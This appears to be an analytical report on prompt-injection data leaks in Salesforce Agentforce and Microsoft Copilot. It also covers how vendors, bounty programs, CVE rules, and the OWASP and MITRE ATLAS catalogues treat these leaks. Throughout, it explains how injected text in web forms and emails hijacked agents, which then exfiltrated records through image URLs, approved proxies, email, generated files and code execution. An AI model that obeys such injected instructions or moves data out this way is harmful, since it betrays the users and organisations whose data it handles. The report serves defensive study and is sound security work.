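Salesforce regained control of the expired domain and began to enforce a list of trusted URLs for its Agentforce and Einstein AI agents. The company said the list would keep the agents from calling or generating malicious links. The list is the broader fix because it also blocks leaks to other addresses that are not on it.

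Salesforce stopped ForcedLeak by regaining the domain that received the leaked data. Salesforce already trusted that domain, so enforcing its list of trusted domains would not have stopped the leak while the domain was still on it. Enforcement does protect against other attacks, as long as Salesforce and its customers keep the list accurate.

Even with both measures in place, a stranger could still submit instructions through the form, and the agent could still follow them. Salesforce acknowledged this, describing the new control as a defence against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection".

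The recommendations for customers included searching existing leads for suspicious submissions and cleaning up text from untrusted sources. A CVE number might have alerted administrators to this work, but ForcedLeak seems not to have one. Searching the leads would also have taken some judgment. A request for an image with odd text in its address is suspicious, but a polite request to include a full list of contacts might come from a confused customer.

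### PipeLeak

In April 2026, the company Capsule Security published PipeLeak, another attack on Agentforce that started from a public lead form. An employee again asked an agent to review a lead, and the agent followed the instructions in it. This time the agent sent the stolen records out by email, as CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes.

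In September 2025, Salesforce restricted the web addresses that an agent could use, but an agent with permission to send email can move data without one. Capsule also showed that one submission could lead the agent to take many records, and it found no cap on the amount, according to Claw Times, which draws on reporting by VentureBeat.

Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the way the data got out "configuration-specific". Customers could already require a person to approve an agent's actions, so on this view a company that let its agent send email without that approval had chosen to take the risk. Capsule objected that requiring approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent.

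Both sides have a point. An agent that can send confidential records to any address without approval is badly configured. But the approval step was optional, and companies that buy automation will often leave it off. Under the CVE Program's rule on surprising defaults, whether PipeLeak counts as a vulnerability depends on how clearly Salesforce had warned customers that a form submission could direct an agent's email.

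After VentureBeat published its article, a Salesforce spokesperson said that the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that human confirmation was now on by default for agents' email actions. Changing the default was the right decision, and probably more useful than fixing the one scenario, but it weakened Salesforce's argument that the problem lay in how customers had set up their agents.

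Capsule had found nearly the same flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Capsule's attack, ShareLeak, used a SharePoint form instead of a lead form. The agent read customer data from connected SharePoint lists and emailed it to the attacker. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the behaviour as suspicious, but the data still leaked. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and assigned it CVE-2026-21520, with a CVSS score of 7.5. When the attack became public, Salesforce had issued neither a CVE number nor an advisory for PipeLeak.

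The same researchers put similar text into a similar form in both products and got data out by the same route. Microsoft called the result a vulnerability, while the other vendor called it a configuration issue. The products differ, and Microsoft may have had a clearer coding error to fix. But Microsoft could have argued something similar, since its bounty rules have excluded badly designed agents that users build for themselves.

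With the earlier Slack AI leak, there are now three published leaks from Salesforce's products to compare:

| Leak | Source of the injected text | How the data left | First response | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, 2024 | Public channel | Link that the victim clicked | Intended behaviour | Patch, after publication |
| ForcedLeak, 2025 | Public web form | Image address on a trusted domain | Acknowledged in three days | Domain regained, trusted URLs enforced |
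| PipeLeak, 2026 | Public web form | Email sent by the agent | "Configuration-specific" | Confirmation on by default, after publication |

Salesforce accepted ForcedLeak quickly, perhaps because an expired domain is so clearly the vendor's mistake. It resisted the other two, where it could point to a feature working as described or to a setting that the customer controlled. In both cases it made a change after the researchers had published. Three leaks are too few to show a policy, and the published accounts don't rule out that Salesforce was already working on a change.

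### Salesforce's bounty program

Salesforce has long run its bounty program by invitation. It has announced total payments in the millions of dollars, but it doesn't seem to have published a table of awards by type of flaw or a total for AI. The awards for ForcedLeak and PipeLeak, if there were any, aren't public either. Invited researchers presumably see more detailed terms.

It is not publicly known whether a new Agentforce leak would be eligible. ForcedLeak suggests Salesforce would accept a leak through a faulty list of approved sites. PipeLeak suggests it might not pay for a leak that an optional setting would have prevented. But other vendors decide separately whether to accept a report and whether to pay for it, and Salesforce may too.

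Salesforce has been more open about how it sorts reports. It says its security team uses an agent built on Agentforce. Researchers fill in a form with required fields, so the team doesn't have to write back for missing details. The agent then analyses the submission, and its recommendation appears in Slack, where a human analyst reviews it.

As in the attacks, an agent that reads vulnerability reports is reading text that strangers submitted through a form. A report about prompt injection may well contain an injection as evidence. Keeping an analyst involved is a sensible precaution for the same reason that confirmation was a sensible default for email.

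### What a published table lets outsiders check

Google's table lets a researcher estimate an award before spending weeks on an attack. The maximum base award for a leak in a flagship Google product is $15,000, and Google treats data theft as a security issue. If the panel rejects a report of such a leak as a content problem, the researcher can cite the data exfiltration category and ask why it doesn't apply. A researcher outside Salesforce's program has no equivalent text to cite.

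Customers can also see from the table that Google offers less for a leak from a minor product than for one from Gmail, and they can ask whether that matches how much private data they keep in each. They can use it to make rough comparisons between vendors.

A table of maximum awards doesn't show what Google typically pays, how often the panel rejects a leak, or how long a fix takes. Google could list the $15,000 award for years without paying it to anyone. Salesforce might be paying its invited researchers more than Google does, but outsiders couldn't tell.

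Vendors can publish their prices and still avoid most low-effort reports by inviting only proven researchers. They do have a reason for secrecy, since a published price attracts people who hope to earn it with little effort, and Google and GitHub have both struggled with the volume of reports. But GitHub, for instance, publishes the awards for its invitation-only VIP program.

Publishing the rules also lets outsiders see when they change. Anyone who compares versions of Microsoft's rules can see that it cut its maximum award for inference manipulation, and can ask why. If Salesforce made a similar cut, only the researchers it had invited could notice.

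## Where do these leaks fall in the OWASP and MITRE ATLAS catalogues?

Bounty programs classify leaks to decide what to pay for them. Two public catalogues also classify attacks on AI systems, but neither awards money or CVE numbers. OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks risks for people building products on language models, and MITRE ATLAS describes attackers' techniques for people defending those products. EchoLeak fits at least three entries in OWASP's list and eight in ATLAS. The entry someone picks tends to suggest which part of the product to repair.

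### What the catalogues are for

OWASP's list is meant to help developers, data scientists and security professionals set priorities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. It has no legal force. Respan (2026), which sells security testing for AI agents, notes that OWASP publishes such documents to raise awareness and give guidance, though auditors and large customers treat them as a baseline.

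ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) resembles ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks, and links many of its entries to their ATT&CK counterparts. Its two main levels are tactics, which are the attacker's goals at a given stage (such as initial access or exfiltration), and techniques, which are ways of achieving those goals. Defenders can use the techniques to plan tests of their own systems. MITRE (2026) describes a project to write playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, and the project's first scenarios included prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

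Neither catalogue determines whether a report describes a vulnerability. OWASP has an entry that covers leaked system prompts, and ATLAS lists extracting one as a technique, but under Microsoft's bug bar such extraction is not a vulnerability. These positions are compatible because a system prompt can help an attacker prepare even if the vendor never promised to keep it secret. OWASP also lists misinformation, which often involves no attacker.

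### The current editions

OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its LLM list on August 3, 2026. The latest release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) seems to be 2026.07, which has 16 tactics.

OWASP's 2026 list keeps all ten categories from the 2025 edition but reorders eight of them, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The numbers are ranks, so most now refer to different categories. For example, LLM06 was excessive agency in 2025 and is unbounded consumption in 2026.

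The entry for unsafe handling of a model's output has moved the most. It was LLM02 in 2023 and LLM05 in 2025, and is now LLM10, while LLM02 is now sensitive information disclosure. Someone who looks up the LLM02 label from an old report of an image leak in the current list could therefore get the wrong category and not notice, because both categories fit the leak. OWASP's identifiers include the year, so quoting them in full, as in LLM02:2026, avoids this confusion.

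ATLAS doesn't have this problem because its identifiers are not ranks, but its entries do change. MITRE revised several techniques for attacks on agents on July 31, 2026, three days before OWASP published its new list.

### EchoLeak step by step

The table divides EchoLeak into seven steps and gives the closest entries for each. Where OWASP's number has changed, both versions appear.

| Step | OWASP LLM Top 10 | MITRE ATLAS |
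|---|---|---|
| The attacker writes an email for Copilot to retrieve and follow | Prompt Injection (LLM01 in both editions) | LLM Prompt Crafting (AML.T0065) and Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066) |
| The email arrives in the employee's mailbox | Prompt Injection | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) |
| Copilot's search retrieves the email | Possibly Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM08:2025, LLM09:2026) | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) |
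| The model follows the email's instructions | Prompt Injection | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) |
| The model picks out private data | Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02 in both editions), possibly Excessive Agency (LLM06:2025, LLM03:2026) | LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) |
| The answer omits the email as a source | No close match | LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation (AML.T0067) |
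| The browser requests an image and sends the data out | Improper Output Handling (LLM05:2025, LLM10:2026) | LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) |

Neither of the two "possibly" entries fits well, but they are included because a reader might reasonably expect them. Vector and embedding weaknesses concern the search that decides what the model sees. Many systems convert passages into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and retrieve the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the user's question. Respan explains that attacks in this category exploit how that search works and may succeed even if the retrieved text contains no instructions. EchoLeak needed the search to find the email, but the harm came from the instructions in the email. Copilot's search also stayed within the employee's permissions.

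Excessive agency means that a product lets a model do damage by giving it too many functions, too many permissions or too much freedom to act alone. Copilot took no action except to write an answer. One could argue that it had too much access, since it could read strangers' email and internal files together, but that access was part of the service Microsoft sold.

Improper output handling fits much better. One scenario in OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* closely resembles EchoLeak, but with a web page instead of an email. A user asks for a summary of the page, hidden instructions make the model collect sensitive content from the conversation, and the data goes to an attacker's server because nothing checks the output. The 2026 edition is more explicit. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the exfiltration channels it names include software that automatically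 fetches outside resources mentioned in a model's answer.

MITRE's ATLAS entry *LLM Response Rendering* describes the channel EchoLeak used, including that no click is needed. In that entry, the browser requests an image directly from the attacker's website. In EchoLeak, Microsoft's list of approved sites would have blocked that request, so Aim routed it through a Microsoft Teams proxy that was on the list, as Reddy and Gujral describe. ATLAS has a general technique for exploiting a flaw to get past a security feature (AML.T0107), but its definition refers to running the attacker's code, and EchoLeak ran none.

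LLM Data Leakage is the safer choice for the fifth step because it covers information from any source the model is connected to. Another ATLAS technique, collecting data from an assistant's RAG database (AML.T0085.000), fits less well because it involves the attacker prompting the assistant to retrieve the data. In EchoLeak the employee's own question did that, and the email only told the model what to do with material already in its input.

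ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the lowest grade, Feasible, means a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Above it are Demonstrated and then Realized, which covers techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. ATLAS grades indirect prompt injection, LLM data leakage and response rendering as Demonstrated, which fits EchoLeak, an attack by researchers on a real product.

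### What each category suggests repairing

In EchoLeak, Aim's email got past the classifier Microsoft already had for screening what goes into the model. An engineer who reads only the label "prompt injection" will probably still think first of screening, and may look for a better classifier. Reading OWASP's whole entry would lead them to look at the rest of the product. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in the 2026 edition, OWASP now tells builders to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and where its output may go.

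The label "improper output handling" points more directly to a fix. OWASP's 2025 text recommends treating the model like any other user and checking its output before another component uses it. For Copilot, that would have meant filtering every way of writing a link or blocking external images. OWASP also recommends a strict content security policy, though mainly against malicious scripts. Better output handling would have stopped the data from leaving by this route, but the email would still have steered the model.

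OWASP now ranks this category last. Advait Patel, who created the security tool DockSec, told ReversingLabs that it fell "because everything above it got more urgent". That may be true of the industry as a whole, but the ranking is based on risk and doesn't account for how easily a team can reduce it. If a team with a product like Copilot worked down the list in order, it would get to the link filter last, even though that is one of the few parts an ordinary code change can repair.

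To limit excessive agency, OWASP recommends giving agents fewer tools, with fewer functions and permissions. Respan adds that trusted code should check every privileged action again when the agent attempts it. For Copilot, reducing privileges could mean keeping outsiders' mail out of any answer that draws on internal files. This would do more to prevent leaks than an output filter, but it would make Copilot less useful to people who want answers about that mail.

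According to Respan, the 2026 edition's entry on sensitive information disclosure includes logs, the arguments an agent passes to its tools and even the timing of answers as places where data can escape, and each should follow the same redaction rules as the answer itself. An image address would need the same treatment. However, redaction software has to recognise the data, and in OWASP's own 2025 scenario the model encodes the data first.

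The remedies for unbounded consumption, a category mostly about runaway computing costs, include a useful defence against leaks. Infosecurity Magazine found advice there to restrict the model's access to networks and internal services so that an attacker cannot send data outside. A team investigating a leak would have little reason to look in that category.

ATLAS has its own list of mitigations, 26 as of September 2025. MITRE also runs D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive techniques. Its page on *LLM Data Leakage*, the fifth step of EchoLeak, defines the technique but lists no related defences and has only an invitation to contribute some.

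### Is there an entry for the scope violation?

Neither OWASP nor MITRE ATLAS seems to have an entry for the LLM scope violation. That is a little surprising for ATLAS, which lists techniques, because Ravia presented the scope violation as a new exploitation technique that might work against other assistants and agents.

OWASP's 2026 entry for prompt injection comes closest to describing a scope violation. Respan's summary uses the term "context-window pooling" for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in the model's input. This mixing explains how a stranger's text can take control, but not whose data the model then uses. The entry for sensitive information disclosure covers the leaked data, whatever the cause. Both entries are needed to describe a scope violation in full.

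The nearest ATLAS technique is the broader one for collecting data from AI services (AML.T0085). Its description mentions assistants with access to data "that a regular user wouldn't be able to access directly", which compares the assistant's access with its user's. By that comparison nothing was wrong in EchoLeak, because the employee could open everything Copilot read. A scope violation is defined by comparing the assistant's access with that of whoever wrote the text it is following. In EchoLeak that was the sender of the email, who could open none of the data.

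A separate entry for scope violations would probably point to a different remedy, which would make it useful. The natural defence is access control based on who wrote each piece of the input, which Reddy and Gujral proposed after EchoLeak. This defence does not obviously follow from advice to filter the input or check the output.

OWASP has a reason not to add such an entry, because its list has only ten places. In 2026 it put several new risks, such as instructions hidden in images and audio, into existing categories because it thought thin new ones would fragment the list. This reason applies less to ATLAS, which already had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025 and has kept adding more.

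### When the assistant is an agent

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, numbered ASI01 to ASI10. Real Python lists goal hijacking and rogue agents among the risks it covers. The LLM list is for models that serve as a component of an application, while the agentic list is for models that call tools, keep memory between sessions and affect other systems. OWASP advises reading both, since many real incidents fall near the boundary between the two.

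EchoLeak is one of them. Copilot searched several stores of company data, which is more than a simple chatbot does, but it only answered a question. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a commentary from the security company Mend.io, suggests ignoring the lists at first and asking whether the system can call tools, whether it remembers anything between sessions, and what it can write to and what uses the result. The last question would have been the most helpful for Copilot, because its answer went to a browser that loaded images automatically.

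PipeLeak, the attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, belongs more clearly on the agentic side. The injected text gave the agent a new goal, which the agent pursued using its permission to send email. Excessive agency is a strong match here, and improper output handling hardly applies because the leak did not depend on how a browser displayed an answer. In ATLAS, the final step changes from response rendering to Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086), whose definition includes sending emails. MITRE grades that technique Realized, one level above the entry for images.

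The recommended fix changes too. A better image filter would not have helped against PipeLeak. Salesforce later began requiring, by default, that a person confirm each email, but that would not have helped against EchoLeak.

The leak that Tenable found through Gemini's browsing tool is harder to classify. Response rendering doesn't fit, because the data left in the tool's own web request and Gemini displayed nothing. The agent-tool technique fits better, since it covers data hidden in what an agent passes to a tool. But ATLAS limits that technique to tools "capable of performing write operations", and most people would call fetching a page a read operation, even though a fetch works about as well as a write for an attacker whose server records every request.

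MITRE added many of its agent techniques in 2025 with help from Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Michael Bargury, the critic of disclosing every successful injection, co-founded Zenity. In OWASP (2026), the announcement of the new LLM list, he says the work is to "contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts". Zenity sells that kind of containment, so he has a commercial interest in this advice, though it may still be right.

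### Do people choose the same categories?

No study seems to have measured how often two people would assign the same leak to the same catalogue entry, but published mappings of EchoLeak suggest that agreement is poor.

Aviatrix, a network security company, describes EchoLeak as a zero-click attack but tags it "User Execution: Malicious Link", an ATT&CK technique that depends on someone opening a link. Aviatrix also tags the attack as poisoning an agent's memory, although EchoLeak did not require Copilot to remember anything. Servtep's *M365 Copilot Zero-Click Prompt Injection (EchoLeak)* uses one ATT&CK technique, Exploit Public-Facing Application. That choice is defensible because ATT&CK has no entry for prompt injection, but ATLAS has a closer match with nearly the same name, whose description includes email as a way in.

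Two web pages are not much evidence, and Aviatrix's page is careless in other ways. It lists EchoLeak as exploited in the wild, although Microsoft said no customers were affected. Still, even a careful analyst could correctly file EchoLeak under prompt injection, information disclosure or output handling.

This overlap does no harm to OWASP's aim of helping builders recognise a danger, because a builder who notices the leak under only one of the three headings has still noticed it. The overlap also helps with threat modelling, in which a team works out in advance how someone might attack its product. Each step in the EchoLeak table is a place where a defender might interrupt the attack, and a single label would hide the other steps. MITRE plainly expects several labels per attack. In its entry on poisoning the data that an agent's tools read (AML.T0099), it notes that the same activity "may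 also constitute" infiltration through a public-facing application.

The defence became weaker in 2026, when OWASP counted incidents for the first time. Its team collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It classified 6,639 of them and left out the other 1,075, about 14%, because they had too little detail. The incident data made up a quarter of the weight in the ranking, and a vote by practitioners made up the rest.

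Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which teams work hard to prevent injections, so fewer successful ones reach a public database. Invicti goes further and says the low count means "the defenses are working".

That may be part of the explanation, but labelling could produce the same result. Microsoft's records for Copirate 365 and SearchLeak, for example, mention information disclosure but not prompt injection. Anyone sorting incidents from those records alone would probably file both under sensitive information disclosure, which came second in OWASP's list with strong support from the incident data. A few Copilot records can't explain a gap in a collection of thousands, but other vendors may write theirs the same way. ForcedLeak and CamoLeak, which seem to have no CVE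 numbers, could be missing from a vulnerability database.

To test whether the database records explain the low count of prompt-injection incidents, OWASP could have two people separately classify a sample of the incidents, using the researchers' write-ups as well as the records and allowing more than one category per incident. If many incidents moved to prompt injection once the classifiers had read the write-ups, the low count would be due more to the records than to good defences.

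## Do these choices push vendors to fix the root cause?

These choices mostly push vendors to close the reported path. The rules allow a redesign, but a vendor can meet all of its vulnerability program's requirements by repairing one link filter. It is less clear how much the rules matter, because vendors might make the same small repairs under any rules if nobody knows how to build something better.

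Some repairs fall between a point fix and a structural fix, and can be called channel-wide fixes. When GitHub turned off images in Copilot Chat after CamoLeak, it closed that exfiltration channel to every attack, including those nobody had reported, but untrusted text could still steer the model.

### What each choice rewards

Paying for each new leak path favours point fixes over structural ones. A company does pay more the longer the underlying weakness lasts, but the sums are too small to push it towards a structural fix. Microsoft would probably pay $12,000 or less for a leak like EchoLeak. The payment also has little connection to the repair. Microsoft awarded Rehberger a bounty for Copirate 365 on December 17, 2025, and finished the fix on March 5, 2026, according to Embrace The Red. He had submitted the work as five separate tickets. Researchers have good reason to do this, because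 three working leaks can earn three awards, while an essay on what they have in common will probably earn nothing.

Excluding known patterns from bounties could either encourage or delay a root-cause fix. Microsoft may decline to pay for a pattern while it investigates "broad mitigations", which frees engineers from answering near-identical reports and gives them time to work on a general fix. But the exclusion has no end date, so it mainly lets Microsoft delay the fix without paying bounties for the pattern. Researchers also have less reason to look for such leaks while the exclusion lasts. An exclusion that expired after six months would favour a structural fix, or at least a channel-wide one.

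Labelling the exfiltration channel as the flaw gives engineers a component to repair and a way to test the repair. In EchoLeak, the obvious repair was to cover the link notation that Microsoft's filter had missed. This label favours narrow fixes, though a team that considers the whole channel may go further. Labelling the injection as the flaw wouldn't necessarily lead to a better repair, because nobody can fully prevent injection and a team under pressure may just retrain a classifier.

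Microsoft has changed at least one such label. It classified SearchLeak as command injection when it published the CVE record on June 4, 2026, according to Lutra Security's copy. In a later copy from STAR Labs, the label is "missing authentication for critical function". The new label shifts attention from the model's tendency to follow instructions in untrusted text to a check that ordinary software can perform.

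CVE numbers similarly divide the problem into flaws that engineers can fix separately, so a single design weakness becomes a list of repaired flaws. In May 2026 Microsoft published three more information disclosure CVEs for its Copilot products, all fixed on its own servers, according to Rewterz's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Expose Data* (2026). Customers can learn from those records that the three flaws are fixed, but not whether they had a common cause. Publication still creates some pressure for a structural fix, because customers who repeatedly see the same product listed may start asking why, but vendors that don't publish avoid that pressure.

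A high severity rating gets engineers assigned to a leak, whereas Microsoft usually closes Low and Moderate cases without a fix. But urgency tends to lead to small repairs, because a team can correct a filter in days and redesigning an assistant takes longer. Severity metrics also don't record how many similar leaks came before.

The CVSS score seems to have little influence on how quickly Microsoft fixes a vulnerability. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) reports that Copirate 365 scored only 5.3, although Microsoft rated it Critical on its own scale. Microsoft took 140 days to fix it. CoSnitch scored 8.8 and took about eight months. Speed also depends on how hard the repair is, so a few cases can't show whether the score matters.

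### What came back in Copilot

Microsoft's Copilot products are the best available test case, because researchers have repeatedly broken them and published the results. The table covers five disclosures. Microsoft has described few of its fixes, so the third column mostly lists what stopped working after each fix.

| Disclosure | Reported and fixed | What was fixed | What recurred later |
|---|---|---|---|
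| EchoLeak, enterprise | January 2025; repair finished about five months later | Leak through links and images in answers | An email steering Copilot; an approved Microsoft service passing data out |
| Reprompt, consumer | Patched January 13, 2026 | One-click leak from a crafted link | A link that carries a prompt |
| SearchLeak, enterprise | CVE published June 4, 2026 | One-click leak through enterprise search | Bing passing data out |
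| CoSnitch, consumer | December 2025; August 18, 2026 | One-click leak and planting of false memories | Nothing published so far |
| ReLeak, enterprise | July 29 to August 20, 2026; September 17 to November 15 | Three zero-click leaks | Too early to tell |

Links carrying a prompt appeared in three attacks. In Reprompt, the victim clicked a genuine Microsoft link (Taler, 2026, *Reprompt*). HackingPassion's *Microsoft Patches Copilot Vulnerability That Leaked Data with One Click* dates the patch to January 13, 2026 and reports that the bypass had worked for five months. Varonis, which had found Reprompt, then tried the same entry technique on the enterprise product. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, reports surprise that it worked there too, since enterprise versions are supposed to have extra safeguards.

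CoSnitch, also found by Varonis, began with a link that ran a prompt as soon as the victim clicked, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*. Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025, before Microsoft patched Reprompt in January. That patch evidently did not stop CoSnitch, which Microsoft fixed seven months later.

People legitimately use links like these to share searches, because the web address contains the query. Microsoft could keep that feature and still fix the whole channel, for example by having Copilot show the prompt and wait for the user to press a key before running it. A user might press the key without reading the prompt, but a link alone could no longer start a search.

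The second recurring element was a Microsoft service that fetched outside addresses on request. EchoLeak sent data out through such a service because it was on Copilot's list of approved sites, and SearchLeak used Bing in the same role. Taler advised security teams to review every approved domain that fetches addresses supplied by users. The first ReLeak chain later used Bing too, this time without a click (Antipov, 2026, *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a Russian news report).

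SearchLeak and ReLeak provide the best evidence of a point fix in the sequence. Microsoft published SearchLeak's CVE on June 4 and received the first ReLeak report on July 29, eight weeks later. Antipov calls the two channels similar but not identical, so Microsoft may have closed one Bing function while Cato found another, as would happen with a point fix.

Microsoft may also have trouble controlling its own lists of approved sites. According to Embrace The Red, Rehberger found that the lists varied between the Office applications that include Copilot, and that some entries seemed to contain individual employees' usernames. A company planning a channel-wide fix would probably start by finding out who added each entry and why.

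Copilot's memory is a third case. Rehberger showed that an uploaded file could plant false memories in the consumer product, and Microsoft told him it had fixed this by December 6, 2025. That same month, Varonis reported that a web page could also plant them when Copilot summarised it. TechRadar reported that instructions planted this way survived a password change. The United Nations University says users can reliably remove them only by reviewing and resetting Copilot's memory themselves. Neither Microsoft nor Varonis found evidence that anyone had used the attack before the patch. If anyone had, a fix on Microsoft's servers might not have removed the instructions already planted in the victim's Copilot memory.

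### ReLeak and the "too little progress" verdict

Cato AI Labs, formerly Aim Labs, published ReLeak on December 3, 2026. All three chains began as EchoLeak had, with an unopened email that Copilot retrieved and obeyed. They differed in how the data left:

- In the first, the browser loaded an image in Copilot's answer and Bing passed the data on. Microsoft fixed this on November 15.
- In the second, Copilot saved a document containing an address with the data in it. Microsoft's servers later processed the file and contacted that address. Microsoft fixed this on November 11.
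- In the third, Copilot ran code that sent the data out directly. Microsoft fixed this on September 17.

The second chain worked even if the employee never opened the document. In Cato's tests, the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, according to Antipov, so an employee who watched every answer carefully would not have seen it leave.

The third chain contradicted Microsoft's documentation, which stated that the code interpreter had no network traffic in or out. Microsoft fixed the flaw in 28 to 50 days, depending on which report date applies, compared with 83 to 109 days for the other two. The fix may have been faster because engineers could hardly dispute the contradiction, or because the repair was easier. Customers can also use the interpreter in agents they build in Copilot Studio, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected those agents.

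ReLeak gives mixed evidence about the EchoLeak repairs. Only the first of its three attack chains sent data out through a known kind of channel. The other two relied on Copilot creating files and running code, so even a perfect repair of the image channel in 2025 would not have stopped them. Faisal similarly argues that each new capability becomes another way for data to leave. But in all three chains, Microsoft's protections against injected text still failed, and a stranger's email could direct the use of an employee's files.

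All three flaws received CVE numbers: CVE-2026-124115 for the Bing route, CVE-2026-124132 for the generated files and CVE-2026-78501 for the code interpreter. The first two were still marked "reserved" when Cato published, so their full records were not yet available. No bounty payment for ReLeak seems to be public, though Microsoft may have paid one.

The code interpreter flaw first scored 7.4 and later 8.6. For a leak that only exposes data, the maximum CVSS 3.1 score is 7.4 if the attack requires user interaction and 8.6 if it doesn't. The assessors may therefore have changed their minds about whether an ordinary question to Copilot counts as interaction, though other combinations of metrics can also produce 7.4.

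Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato has a commercial reason to say so. Its website, where Simonovich's article appeared, offers products for securing AI agents and for testing them with simulated attacks, and customers who trusted Microsoft's defences would need these less. The chains, dates and CVE numbers don't depend on that interest, but whether progress was "too little" depends on what one expected. Microsoft took about five months to deal with EchoLeak and at most three and a half to deal with any part of ReLeak, so it got faster. But it had not stopped Copilot from obeying an outsider's email, which is presumably what Cato meant.

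Microsoft doesn't seem to have answered the criticism publicly. Its advisory says customers don't need to take any action. After EchoLeak, a spokesperson told Goldman that the company was adding "defense-in-depth measures", meaning several layers of protection in case one fails. ReLeak got past whatever layers were in place by the summer of 2026.

### Other explanations

Leaks may keep recurring in Copilot for reasons other than bounties and CVE rules. Copilot is a prominent target, it keeps gaining features, and more people study it each year. Searching for leaks has also become easier. According to Antipov, Cato's researchers directed AI agents that wrote tests, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. With more searching, the number of published leaks could rise even while Copilot's security improved.

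Microsoft could not have completely fixed the model either. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, using attacks adapted to each defence. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. A vendor that spent its whole security budget on making the model resist injections would still be vulnerable.

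Rehberger concludes that a vendor can realistically enforce limits only on the external channel of such a system, because injection "does not have a deterministic fix". If he is right, Microsoft's attention to filters and approved sites is a reasonable engineering choice rather than a symptom of bad incentives. Closing the channel also protects against injections that nobody has written yet, which no classifier can guarantee.

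But if vendors should focus on the channels through which data leaks, Microsoft could have done more. Embrace The Red describes a measure, adopted by Google and OpenAI, that lets the assistant open an address without the user's approval only if the company's search index already lists it as a public page. A new address that an attacker constructs to contain a stolen email would not be in the index. Rehberger notes that small amounts of data can still escape, and he did not think Copilot had a comparable measure yet. OpenAI and Google adopted this measure while also rewarding reports of individual flaws, which suggests that such rewards don't prevent a vendor from making a broader fix.

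Researchers have developed fuller structural fixes. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that uses two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads untrusted text but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before anything is sent. An email could still mislead the second model about what the email says, but it could not add a step to the program.

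CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of assistants in simulated email, banking and travel accounts, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The loss is modest for a much stronger guarantee, but someone has to write the rules, and a simulated mailbox is much tidier than a company's. Microsoft researchers published a related design, FIDES, in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025). It labels data by trustworthiness and confidentiality and enforces rules about where the data can go. So Microsoft was working on the root cause while it patched Copilot, but it is not clear from its public advisories whether any of that work protects Copilot.

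UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* judged that the SearchLeak patch left the underlying architecture unchanged. That seems right, and ReLeak supports it. Microsoft may have left the architecture alone because its vulnerability program rewarded point fixes, because a redesign would have made Copilot worse, or because the research was not ready. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing vendors with similar assistants but different vulnerability programs, and no such study seems to exist.

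### What studies of ordinary software found

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) studied how vendors of conventional software respond to disclosure. It used records from CERT, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, and the security site SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors released patches before and after a flaw became public. Disclosure made a vendor without a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws.

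Several of the disputes over AI assistants fit that result. Slack patched its assistant after PromptArmor published, and Salesforce changed its email default after an article about PipeLeak. But Arora and colleagues measured how soon a patch arrived, not how much it repaired. A vendor could respond to publication within a day by blocking one web address. A deadline may even favour the smaller repair, because it is the one the vendor can finish in time.

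Public disclosure also works differently for hosted assistants. When customers install their own software, publishing a flaw exposes them until each has a patch, and angry customers put pressure on the vendor. Microsoft can repair Copilot for everyone at once, and finders such as Aim, Varonis and Cato waited until it had, so publication came too late to speed up the repairs.

Stock prices may give vendors another reason to care about security flaws. *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (Telang and Wattal, 2007) found that a software vendor lost about 0.6% of its market value on average when someone announced a flaw in its product, and more if no patch was available. That would give vendors a reason to have a patch ready when a flaw is announced, as was the case for all the Copilot disclosures. It gives them much less reason to replace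 a design, because investors can't easily tell whether a patch fixes the root cause.

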